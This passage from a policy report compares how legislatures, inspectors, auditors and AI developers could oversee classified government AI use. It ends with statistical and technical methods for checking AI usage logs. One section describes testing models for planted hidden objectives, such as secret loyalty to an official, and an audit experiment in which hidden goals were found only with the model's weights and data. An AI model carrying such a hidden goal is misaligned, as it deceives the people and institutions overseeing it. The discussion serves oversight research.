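| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the operation is not ongoing, with two exceptions | Review possible if both also agree that the matter is of significant national interest |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | The law excludes particular operations | Still excluded |
| France: parliamentary delegation on intelligence | No information on current operations or the government's instructions about them | Review possible, but not of operational methods |
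| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A minister may block a review that would harm national security, but must give reasons | The block ends |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | No authority over the armed forces' cyber units; the government may withhold some information about the intelligence agencies | The same limits |

The British law is less strict than the paper suggests. Section 2(3) of the Justice and Security Act 2013 also lets the committee consider an operation at the prime minister's request, or if it relies only on information that the government or an agency volunteers. The committee could therefore lawfully receive a notice about a current operation, although it couldn't demand one.

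The paper also scores the German panel as unable to compel disclosure, but Section 5 of the panel's governing statute lets it demand files and stored data, enter the agencies' offices and question their staff. The government can refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting the core of executive decision-making, but the panel still has a better claim to an intelligence agency's AI logs than its score implies. Canada's committee could review a current operation unless the minister objected, so including it might have raised the paper's count.

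These limits restrict advance notice more than later access to logs. Once an operation was over, the Canadian committee could ask to see how an agency had used a model. The Australian committee could not, because its exclusion covers past operations as well as current and proposed ones. The French delegation could learn about a finished operation, but the government might argue that a log of prompts and tool calls reveals its methods.

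Malik and colleagues coded the statutes themselves, then checked their reading by having three separate copies of a language model code the six bodies without seeing the paper. The copies agreed on 30 of 36 scores, and all three scored only the US committees as clearly able to receive notice of a current operation. Their scores differed most on the power to compel disclosure. They exactly matched the team's scores in only 53 percent of cases, and where they differed, the team had usually been more generous. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and Malik and colleagues accept that the exercise doesn't replace a second human coder.

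### The 72-hour notice

As a remedy, the paper proposes that the government notify legislators within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. The duty would apply to systems that can start an operation without a person approving each attack, and only to offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to confirm that it had identified who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could later publish a redacted summary.

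Much of the model comes from the Canadian law. A minister could delay the committee's review of an operation while it was running, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. Someone outside the executive would already know that the operation existed, so the government could not avoid review by waiting for it to be forgotten.

In a closed session, the committee could ask the weapon's technical reviewers whether they had examined the authorization record, what they had weighed in judging proportionality, and how senior the approving officer was. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that legislators tend to neglect such detailed inspection, but hope that a dated notice about one operation would prompt members to act, much as a voter's complaint does.

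If the duty began only after an internal review, a government could still evade it by declining to complete the review. The paper therefore recommends that the duty begin with the authorization. Even then, the government would decide whether a system counted as autonomous.

The proposal covers only a small part of classified AI use. It would not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab or the misidentified Chinese ship, since neither involved a cyber weapon and people approved both actions. The paper's three case studies provide little evidence of how well the notice would work, because two concern Russian and Chinese operations and the third, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, became public in 2010.

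The scores also leave out specialist bodies, which do much of the operational review in these countries. In Australia, for example, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine particular operations, which the parliamentary committee is not allowed to do.

### Norway's direct access

Norway's EOS Committee oversees all public bodies that do intelligence, surveillance or security work, including military intelligence and special forces. An operation therefore can't move from one overseer to another, as it can between Title 10 and Title 50 in US law. The Storting, Norway's parliament, elects the committee's seven members, who may not be sitting legislators or former employees of the services. According to the EOS Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), five have political backgrounds and two have legal and technological expertise. The members work part-time, and a full-time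 secretariat supports them. In 2025 the committee spent about 52 million kroner (roughly $5 million), carried out 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative.

During inspections, Norway's oversight committee can search the services' systems without telling them what it is searching for. A service therefore can't choose which records the committee sees or easily learn whom the committee suspects. In the US Senate's torture inquiry, by contrast, the CIA chose how to deliver the records and later searched the investigators' drive. The Norwegian committee must still place some trust in the intelligence service, because it works at terminals on the service's premises, and the service could presumably record the searches unless technical controls prevented this.

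The committee may demand access to archives, registers, buildings and equipment. It has the same rights over companies that help the services, which could include an AI vendor. A service must comply even if it objects, but it can have its objection recorded, and the committee then includes the objection in its annual report. Current and former officials must testify, and anyone who deliberately obstructs the committee can be imprisoned for up to a year.

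Even so, the committee can't read some important records, including what the intelligence service classes as "particularly sensitive information", such as the identities of human sources and details of some operations abroad. It receives regular updates on how much information is in this category and can read it once the service no longer considers it so sensitive. It also can't demand ministries' internal documents, so it probably couldn't see a minister's conversation with a chatbot. In a crisis or war, when the armed forces might use AI most heavily, the government can suspend the committee's work until the Storting decides otherwise. The committee can criticize a service but can't give it orders.

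Norway's EOS Committee paid particular attention to the intelligence service's use of AI in 2025. It also devoted its annual conference to AI and oversight. The heads of three Norwegian services attended, as did representatives of Britain's inspectors and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ.

### The unlawfully stored email subject lines

A Norwegian case from the same year shows how direct access works in practice. Norway's intelligence service collects communications that cross the border through fiber-optic cables. It may store metadata, such as an email's sender, recipient and time, in bulk for up to 18 months, but it may store the contents only in a targeted way that a court has authorized.

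According to the EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025), the committee asked the service on December 20, 2024 how it made sure that its metadata store contained only metadata. In January 2025 the service discovered that the store included email subject lines, which both regard as content. The service disabled the software module responsible, then found two more in April. It didn't fully stop storing subject lines until around the beginning of September. In mid-September it deleted the whole dataset without having measured how many subject lines it contained.

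The head of the service argued that the case proved the system worked, because internal controls had found the problem and the committee could follow the response almost in real time. The committee's question came only weeks before the discovery and may have prompted it. But the service found the subject lines, even though the committee had its own access cards and several workstations at the service. The committee criticized the service for the storage and for doing too little to prevent it.

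Purchased software was part of the cause. Its basic design followed international internet standards, under which a subject line accompanies a message and isn't part of its content. The service kept a list of the data types it stored, but the list was long and changed often without adequate documentation. A commercial AI system could likewise sort information into categories that don't match a country's law. A reviewer with full access to its logs might not notice the mismatch unless someone had documented what each field contained.

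The deletion protected people's privacy, but it also destroyed the best evidence of how many people the error had affected. If an agency found unlawful material in an AI log, an overseer would want a count, and perhaps a protected sample, before the agency deleted anything.

The Norwegian committee's access is also limited to the intelligence service's own systems, so it can't search a foreign partner's computers when the partner collects information at Norway's request. In 2025 the committee urged the service to have partners report any collection that broke the service's instructions. The committee would depend on similar reports if a partner ran an AI model for Norway.

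### Dutch powers and automated inspection

The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) oversees the civilian and military intelligence services. The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 gives it direct access to their data and requires their employees to cooperate. Unlike Norway's committee, it can make some binding decisions. In June 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, its complaints division ordered the services to delete five large datasets they had kept unlawfully. A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 also lets the CTIVD halt certain cyber operations in progress, though the government can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Most of the committees in the table cannot insist on being told about operations of this kind.

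In 2022 the CTIVD also reviewed commercial automated tools that the services used to search public sources, and concluded that the law provided too few safeguards for them. Much the same concern arises when an analyst asks a chatbot to compile a profile from public and purchased data, although the tools in the review were not frontier models.

In *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019), Kilian Vieth and Thorsten Wetzling, then at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, argued that overseers could not keep up with automated agencies if they inspected files by hand. They wanted overseers to have direct access to agencies' logs and run their own software on them, for example to look for unusual searches. This requires technical staff and systems that produce usable records. Norway's committee had to ask the intelligence service to build oversight functions into its cable collection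 system. It was still following their development in 2025, more than a year after the service could first use the system to produce intelligence.

### MI5's "ungoverned" data

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approves and inspects surveillance. Its judicial commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, review many of the most intrusive warrants after a minister approves them. Its inspectors check how agencies use their powers and can require them to provide documents and system access. A panel of technical experts advises the office. IPCO mainly oversees investigatory powers, so it could examine a model that analyzes intercepted messages but probably not one that picks military targets.

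The worst known failure of this oversight system began under IPCO's predecessors. MI5 kept data collected under warrants on a computer system known in court papers as the "technology environment". MI5 had to review the data regularly and destroy whatever it no longer needed. In *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, found serious failures to comply from late 2014.

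In November 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance, the Interception of Communications Commissioner inspected MI5 and found that it kept some intercepted material too long and deleted some inadequately. On November 18, 2014, an internal MI5 minute recorded that the agency was keeping a vast amount of data it didn't need. Eight days later, another inspection concluded that MI5's compliance was good.

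MI5's own warnings became more serious. A paper from January 2016 described data in "ungoverned spaces", and another compared much of the system to the "wild west". In October 2018 staff told the executive board that MI5's systems were not handling data legally. That month MI5 told the Home Office, its parent ministry, that it no longer needed to brief the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) because it had lowered the risk from red to amber. On January 24, 2019, a committee of the board decided to inform IPCO. A week later, MI5 wrote to the commissioner that implementation of the new surveillance law had "gone well so far", and it did not report the problem until February 21.

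IPCO's inspectors arrived on March 18 and reported on March 29 that MI5 should have told the commissioner about the risks by January 2018. On April 5 the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, decided that MI5 had held the data unlawfully and that judges had approved warrants without knowing the true position. He warned that judges would probably reject future applications unless MI5 could show that it would handle new material lawfully. By October the inspectors were satisfied with the new arrangements, but MI5 had barely begun deleting old data.

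Once the inspectors knew where to look, they found the extent of the problem within days. Their legal powers had made little difference for years because nobody had pointed them to the right part of the system, and MI5 itself did not fully know what was stored there. An agency could keep AI logs in a similarly obscure place, so an overseer needs access to the logs, a complete inventory of the agency's AI systems, and an independent way to check that inventory. The threat to reject warrants also gave IPCO leverage that Norway's committee lacks.

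The tribunal found no evidence that MI5 officers had tried to hide the failures, but called the board's delay in reporting them a serious misjudgment. MI5 had also breached its duty to be frank with the home secretary when asking for warrants, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. In March 2017 a report to the home secretary rated the risk of MI5 breaking the law "very high", yet ministry officials did not ask how the system worked or what was wrong. Privacy International, one of the groups that brought the case, accused successive home secretaries of ignoring the signs and continuing to approve warrants in its statement *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5*.

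### False evidence in the Agent X case

In another MI5 case, IPCO's inspectors reached the right conclusion and then withdrew it. The BBC planned to report that a violent extremist, known in court as Agent X, had abused two partners and was an MI5 informant. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who its informants are. The Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC and R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025) explains that MI5's head of communications told the BBC's reporter in June 2020 that the man was an informant. In January 2022 a senior officer nevertheless told the High Court that MI5 had kept to its policy with the BBC.

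IPCO first reviewed the case in 2022. For each inspection of informant cases, MI5 gives it a complete list of the informants authorized in the period, and the inspectors choose some to examine. They studied Agent X's case in detail that August and concluded from MI5's own material that the agency had disclosed his status, according to a chronology from IPCO (2025). When MI5 saw the draft report, it insisted that this was wrong. The commissioner, by then Sir Brian Leveson, asked for records from the time. MI5 had none that supported its account but supplied the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding, partly because the reporter's court statement had not said that MI5 confirmed the man's role, but it strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* later revealed the change.

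The false evidence was discovered only because the reporter found his notes and recordings of the conversations. In July 2025 the court ruled that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the commissioner and the lawyers (special advocates) who represented the BBC's interests in closed hearings. Two investigations commissioned by MI5 had blamed a series of mistakes and found no deliberate deception. The court said serious procedural flaws made their conclusions unreliable for now.

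The prime minister then ordered a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Act (IPCO, *Agent X Investigation*). The investigation, led by deputy commissioner Sir John Goldring, found "serious and systemic failures" (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026). The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised to strengthen oversight of MI5 (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). On November 3, 2026, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest. Police could still send prosecutors evidence of other offenses (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

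The case casts doubt on the 72-hour proposal's assumption that false testimony is hard to sustain under questioning. When the special advocates asked about MI5's account in closed proceedings, the agency affirmed it and added detail. But the officer who gave the evidence had not taken part in the conversations with the reporter. The court has since advised that the person who knows most about a matter should give the evidence, or that the witness should name the people who supplied it. Malik and colleagues similarly propose that committees question the staff who reviewed a weapon.

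IPCO's inspectors could read MI5's files, but they dropped a correct finding when the agency contradicted it. An AI log could strengthen inspectors' position because it would record an exchange before anyone had a reason to defend a version of events. Inspectors would still need a rule against removing a finding on an agency's assurance without a supporting record.

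## Other candidates: the privacy board, the congressional auditor, AI companies and new offices

The closest American equivalent to Norway's committee or Britain's inspectors is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Only one of its five seats has been filled since early 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is far larger, but the intelligence agencies have limited its access for decades. Other proposals would rely on the companies that build the models or on a new congressional office.

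| Candidate | What it may see | Who can dismiss or defund it | Cleared technical staff | Past findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy board | Agency records on counterterrorism, except covert action | The president can currently remove members; Congress sets the budget | Very few | The NSA's phone-records program had no valid legal basis |
| GAO | Most agency records, but little about core intelligence work | Congress | Some, within a workforce of thousands | Weak planning and record-keeping in Pentagon AI projects |
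| AI developer | Whatever its contract allows | The agency can end the contract | Yes, with the best knowledge of the model | Foreign governments' misuse of commercial products |
| New congressional office | Whatever Congress manages to obtain | Congress | Planned | None |

### The privacy board's mandate and reports

The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to watch over civil liberties as the government's powers grew (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Congress created one inside the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

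The privacy board may read any executive agency's relevant records, including classified ones, and interview officials. It can ask the attorney general to subpoena a company. But its mandate covers only efforts to protect the country from terrorism, and since 2015 it has had no right to information that an agency considers related to covert action. It could ask how the NSA uses a model to look for terrorists in intercepted messages, but it probably could not review the strike on the school in Minab or the report about the Chinese ship's cargo. Analysts use the same general-purpose model for many kinds of work, so an agency could dispute which sessions concern terrorism.

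The board's best-known report, from January 2014, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Three of the five members concluded that the statute did not authorize the program, although FISA court judges had been approving it since 2006. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The board's 2014 report on Section 702 was much more favorable. In a second report on Section 702, in 2023, the members split three to two over whether a court should approve searches of the collected data for information about Americans.

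These reports assessed whole programs, and each took many months or years. Travis LeBlanc, a Democratic member of the board, complained in 2021 that its long review of XKEYSCORE, an NSA search tool, read more like a book report than an independent analysis. Some of the board's work also stays secret. Emails in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) show that the board hurried to finish a classified "deep dive" on the CIA before departures left it without a quorum.

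### The 2025 removals

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats. One of them, the computer scientist Edward Felten, was the member best equipped to understand an AI system. The fifth seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

Felten and LeBlanc sued and won in May 2025 before Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-record searches in 2009 as a FISA court judge. He declared the dismissals null and void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) soon suspended his ruling. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the appeals judges thought the government would probably win because nothing in the statute clearly limits the president's power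 to remove members. In July, the full court declined to reconsider the suspension.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court then held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect agency heads from dismissal if their agencies exercise executive power, as the law firm Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains. The privacy board case was still undecided on November 13, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too.

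To win, the two former members must show that the board's statute restricts removal even though it doesn't mention it. Congress's deletion in 2007 of a clause under which members served at the president's pleasure helps them. They must also show that *Slaughter* permits the restriction, and they can argue that it does because the board only investigates and advises, and so exercises little or no executive power. If they lose on either point, a president could dismiss any member who criticized an AI program.

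In *Watching the Watchers*, LeBlanc told Hendrix that the board needs three members to conduct business. The staff can still publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they produced one supporting Section 702, and Senator Ron Wyden told colleagues and the public that "no one should fall for it", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Wyden is a consistent critic, so his reaction is weak evidence about the report's quality. But the 2023 report included a dissent, which a board with one member can't produce.

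The board is also poorly equipped to search AI logs. PCLOB said in its September 2025 *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it used no AI of the kind covered by White House policy and did not expect to. Even with a quorum, it would need new tools and more engineers before it could review more than a small sample of sessions.

### GAO's audit powers and the intelligence agencies

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term. Only Congress can remove the comptroller, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specific causes such as neglect of duty, so *Slaughter* probably does not let the president dismiss one. Congress could still cut GAO's funding. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting it by nearly half, but the proposal did not become law.

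GAO has a general right to inspect agency records, and agencies must tell it about their duties, powers and activities, as GAO explained in 2001 testimony. If an agency refuses, GAO can eventually sue. But it can't sue over records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and those records could include most intelligence agencies' AI logs.

The CIA has resisted GAO for longer than most agencies. In a 1994 memorandum, the CIA explained that it had limited early audits by relying on its director's authority to protect intelligence sources and methods and to spend some money without normal receipts. The two agencies eventually agreed that GAO would stop trying to audit the CIA. GAO testified in 2001, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that it had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s because it couldn't get enough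 information.

In 2010 Congress tried to clarify GAO's access but left the details to the director of national intelligence. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3308*, the director writes the rules for GAO's access to the intelligence agencies and may amend them at any time, after consulting the comptroller general. The resulting directive, ODNI's *ICD 114*, makes it policy to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible". But when GAO audits core intelligence activities, including collection, agencies generally must not give it information that falls within the intelligence committees' purview. McClanahan, a national security lawyer, told House appropriators that this was a "severely restrictive" reading of GAO's authority. FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* also pointed to the directive's limits on information about sources and methods.

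If GAO asked the NSA for a month of chatbot sessions, the NSA could reply that its analysts were working on intercepts and that only the intelligence committees should see that material. GAO might do better with Special Operations Command, where the analyst in the ship case worked. Under the directive, the Pentagon's own policies govern access to military programs outside the national intelligence budget. But if the chatbot searched NSA intercepts, the NSA might object to releasing that part of the session.

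GAO has relevant experience. It employs technologists and auditors with security clearances, and in 2022 it recommended that the Pentagon improve its list of AI projects. But it has published no audit of individual exchanges between officials and a model on a secret network.

### Proposals to expand GAO's role

The extra auditors Forethought wants for GAO would help with the military systems it can already examine, but the same directive would restrict them at the intelligence agencies. Congress would also have to rewrite the access law, perhaps by stating that cleared GAO staff may see AI usage logs regardless of the director's rules.

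The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* proposes that GAO, or a new body equally independent of the president, test the models themselves for hidden objectives, such as loyalty to a particular official. It argues that every institution now able to do this belongs to the executive branch, which has no reason to look for a model that secretly favors its own leaders.

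The testers would need a great deal of access. The foundation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data. A team that could only question the model failed. GAO would therefore need the developers' most valuable secrets as well as the government's. It would also still need usage logs, because its tests would not detect an official giving improper orders to a normal model.

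GAO's independence may soon depend on a confirmation vote. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO as comptroller general. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, noted that this would put a top White House budget official in charge of a legislative agency. Under federal law, a bipartisan group of congressional leaders recommends candidates, but Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, reported that a Senate aide said the nomination had bypassed that process.

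Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.' Trump's GAO pick vows to oversee*). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, opposed him in *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), arguing that his confirmation would put GAO's independence at risk for 15 years. A Senate committee advanced the nomination by December 1, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, kept it out of a planned vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). The long term that protects a comptroller from the appointing president would also protect Ueland from later presidents and, in practice, from most later Congresses.

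### What developers can notice

A developer knows how its model normally behaves and sees the ways many different customers try to get around its filters, so its engineers might recognize tampering that an agency's lawyers would miss. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. Its staff had detected the activity in September and closed the accounts. The hackers were using Anthropic's commercial service, where the company could investigate their activity, but a developer usually can't do the same on an isolated government network, especially under a contract that forbids it to keep the exchanges.

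A vendor may know little about a government customer, as a case involving Microsoft shows. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services only after this report, the following month. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

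Developers also depend on the executive branch for much more than contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the Commerce Department controls export licenses for AI chips, other agencies enforce antitrust law, and security officials decide which products the government may buy. A company could therefore lose a great deal by reporting the government, even if no official threatened it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made that risk clear to the rest of the industry.

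A developer has another conflict of interest when its own model makes a mistake. If it investigated the false report about the Chinese ship, it would have a commercial reason to blame the analyst. Its executives are also unelected, yet they would decide whether a secret operation was acceptable.

### OpenAI's program for oversight bodies

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), published on August 18, says that the company does not oversee the government and should not, because that responsibility belongs to elected officials and public institutions. This is compatible with its February claim that it could verify how the Pentagon was using its models, if the company checks only whether a customer is keeping to its contract.

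OpenAI plans to give democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that help authorized reviewers examine a model's inputs, outputs and tool use. The participating institutions would keep the evidence and their findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. OpenAI argues that small teams working by hand can't review systems that operate at machine speed.

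The program could give a body like the privacy board tools it lacks. But it provides no right to see any logs, and $5 million is small next to the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract. The program also benefits OpenAI commercially, because the company can reassure military customers that it won't investigate them, and overseers learn to use its products. A reviewer who used an OpenAI model to examine OpenAI's systems would need to check some of the results with a different model or by hand.

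### The case for developer monitoring

The main argument for developer monitoring is that a company's software could raise an alarm months before an auditor saw the log. The developer is also outside the military chain of command, so an officer who could order a subordinate to ignore an alert couldn't give that order to the company's engineers.

A legal duty to report would avoid some of the objections to making companies judge their customers. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, which decides with law enforcement what to investigate. Congress could require AI developers to send alerts from classified systems to an inspector general and the intelligence committees. The company would not decide whether anyone had broken the law, and it could tell an angry customer that the law required the report. Banks file millions of these reports a year, partly because they face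 penalties for reporting too little, so an AI rule would need a narrow definition of what to report.

Companies that favor monitoring have commercial interests too. Anthropic's contractual limits support its reputation for safety, which helps it sell to cautious customers and recruit researchers, though they also cost it Pentagon business. xAI, which set no conditions, has the opposite interest. A reporting duty that applied to every vendor would keep the Pentagon from choosing the one that scrutinized its use of AI the least.

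### O'Keefe's proposal for congressional approval

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve some AI systems before officials can use them. He starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, and argues that if one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as who heads the department. He adds that Congress can't write rules for every decision an AI system might make, but it can judge a particular system using its test results.

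Congress would define "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. It would ban AI in those areas unless a statute allowed it. To get permission, the president would submit a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later changes would be allowed. Congress could amend the proposal and approve it through an ordinary law. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who knowingly helped them.

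O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications to find possible crimes and recommend prosecutions. It might catch many real criminals, but a malicious government could use it to search for offenses by its opponents and ignore those of its allies. Defendants would find this hard to challenge in court, because claims of selective prosecution rarely succeed.

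Congress would create a Congressional AI Research Office to evaluate the proposals. It would have separate majority and minority staff and some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. Cleared employees with secure computers would assess classified systems. The office would give minority members their own technical advice, which they now often lack.

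### Gridlock and partisanship

Because AI would be banned by default in the protected areas, no new system could be used there if Congress did nothing. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable concern but considers weak oversight more dangerous. Section 702 lapsed in June even though leaders of both parties had long considered the program valuable, which suggests that gridlock is a real risk. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing each proposal a vote by a fixed date, as it has done for some trade agreements.

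Under pressure from the military, Congress might instead approve "frontier models for intelligence analysis" in a single sentence and never return to the subject. The main clause of the 2001 law authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks was only 60 words long, and presidents relied on it for more than two decades of operations in many countries. Detailed approvals would be too narrow, because the technology changes quickly. In a protected area, a change of vendor like the Pentagon's move away from Claude might have required a new law unless Congress had approved such substitutions in advance.

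Dividing the research office by party would not keep politics out of it. Each side might produce a report supporting its own position, and the majority could underfund the office. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its earlier source of technical advice, in 1995 after Republicans won control, even though both parties had shared control of the office's board. A separate minority staff would at least make it harder for the majority to hide a serious fault in a system, if classification rules let the minority tell colleagues about it.

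### Approving a system and reviewing its use

O'Keefe considers approval in advance "at least as important" as later review, because AI can do damage quickly and on a large scale. Approval works well for stopping an agency from deploying a system designed for abuse, but less well when officials misuse an acceptable system. For example, Congress might approve a model to help counterintelligence officers investigate foreign spies, and a manager might then use it to profile journalists. The system would still match its approved description, and only the logs would show the misuse.

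O'Keefe's proposed categories also leave out much of the classified use that has caused concern. The Maduro raid, the Minab strike and the Chinese ship all involved foreign operations, while his examples are mostly domestic. He would also let agencies test systems without approval, because they couldn't prepare a proposal otherwise. An agency could abuse this exception by running a long "test" on real people's data, so he wants Congress to define testing carefully.

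The approval law could solve part of the access problem. O'Keefe suggests that Congress attach reporting requirements and expiration dates, and cancel an approval if an agency ignores the conditions. One condition could require the agency to keep complete logs and let the research office's cleared staff search them. Congress would have more leverage before approval than a committee requesting logs after an operation, because the agency could not legally use the system until both chambers agreed to the terms.

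## How a reviewer could find abuse in millions of records

Suppose Congress followed O'Keefe's approach and let cleared staff from a research office search an agency's AI logs. The staff would still have to confirm that the logs were complete, choose which records to read, work out what each user was doing, question the people involved and report what they found. An agency can obstruct each step without openly refusing access, and the number of records makes choosing what to read especially hard.

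### Checking that nothing is missing

Chained hashes can't reveal a record that the system never wrote, so a reviewer also has to compare the log with traces that the same activity leaves elsewhere. Login records are the simplest. Every prompt should fall within a period when its user was logged in, and a user who logs in every day but never sends a prompt may be working through an unlogged tool. Network records show when data passed between a user's computer and the model's servers, and how much, even if encryption hides the content. A burst of traffic with no matching prompt in the log suggests an unlogged exchange. These comparisons work only if different administrators keep the different records, because one person who controlled them all could alter them to match.

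Computing use is harder to disguise, because a model can't answer without using processors. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI in use, found that four major vendors already produce a count of tokens (words or pieces of words) for each request. A reviewer could add up the tokens in the log and compare the total with the amount of work the machines did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar audit for cloud companies, which would calculate each customer's computing use as

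$$C = F \times u \times t \times m$$

Here $F$ is the top speed of one chip, $u$ is the share of that speed in use, $t$ is the running time in seconds and $m$ is the number of chips. The company would then check the result against the chip-hours it had billed.

The amount of computing an operator declares will never exactly match the amount measured. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that there is no simple way to measure a chip's rate of computation from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a training run that does 50 percent more computing than its operator declares, because the chips repeat some steps to save memory. Answering prompts involves less of this repetition, but a reviewer would still have to allow a margin of error.

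Computing records can expose only large gaps in the logs. If an administrator turned off logging for one hour of a steady day, about 4 percent of the day's computing would have no matching log entries. A hundred prompts kept out of a log of millions would make far too small a difference to notice. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job and can confirm when a chip was idle, which would help reviewers detect smaller gaps.

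These methods only help with systems the reviewer knows about. The European think tank interface wants intelligence agencies to keep a mandatory inventory of the databases they use, including those on companies' servers. A reviewer could check a similar inventory of AI systems against contracts and equipment purchases.

### Checking that the records are genuine

A log can have the right number of entries and still be false. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows how a reviewer could test entries by running them through the model again. Repeat runs often differ slightly, because tiny rounding errors depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the system handles at once. When Cankaya recorded those details, he could reproduce a small model's internal calculations exactly for several kinds of Nvidia chip. If a share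 $p$ of the entries is false and the reviewer reruns $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one entry in a thousand is false, 3,200 reruns give a 96 percent chance.

To rerun logged prompts, the reviewer would need the model's weights, which developers guard closely. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that access to a model's inner layers was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another, though they tested this only on small classifiers. Rerunning would not catch an insider who replaced an improper exchange with a real one about something harmless. Only a hash taken before the switch would reveal the replacement.

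### An illustrative day on the Pentagon's AI platform

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, had 1.5 million users in June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, and 1.7 million by the start of September, according to Fortune (2026). No comparable figures are public for the secret networks. For illustration, assume that 1.5 million people each send ten prompts a day. That makes $N$ = 15 million records, and suppose that $A$ = 100 of them are abusive. If a reviewer reads $n$ records at random, the chance of seeing at least one abusive record is about

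$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^A$$

With a sample of 10,000, the chance is about 6 percent. To find the sample needed for a 95 percent chance, the reviewer can rearrange the formula:

$$n = N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/A}\right) \approx 440{,}000$$

A clean sample would also prove little. A reviewer who read 10,000 records and found no abuse could say with 95 percent confidence only that the day's log contained fewer than about 4,500 abusive records. If the abuse continued, a reviewer who read 10,000 new records every day would have a 95 percent chance of finding an example within about 45 days. Glenn Fine's staff needed only 77 FBI files to find violations the bureau had not reported, because more than a fifth of the files contained them.

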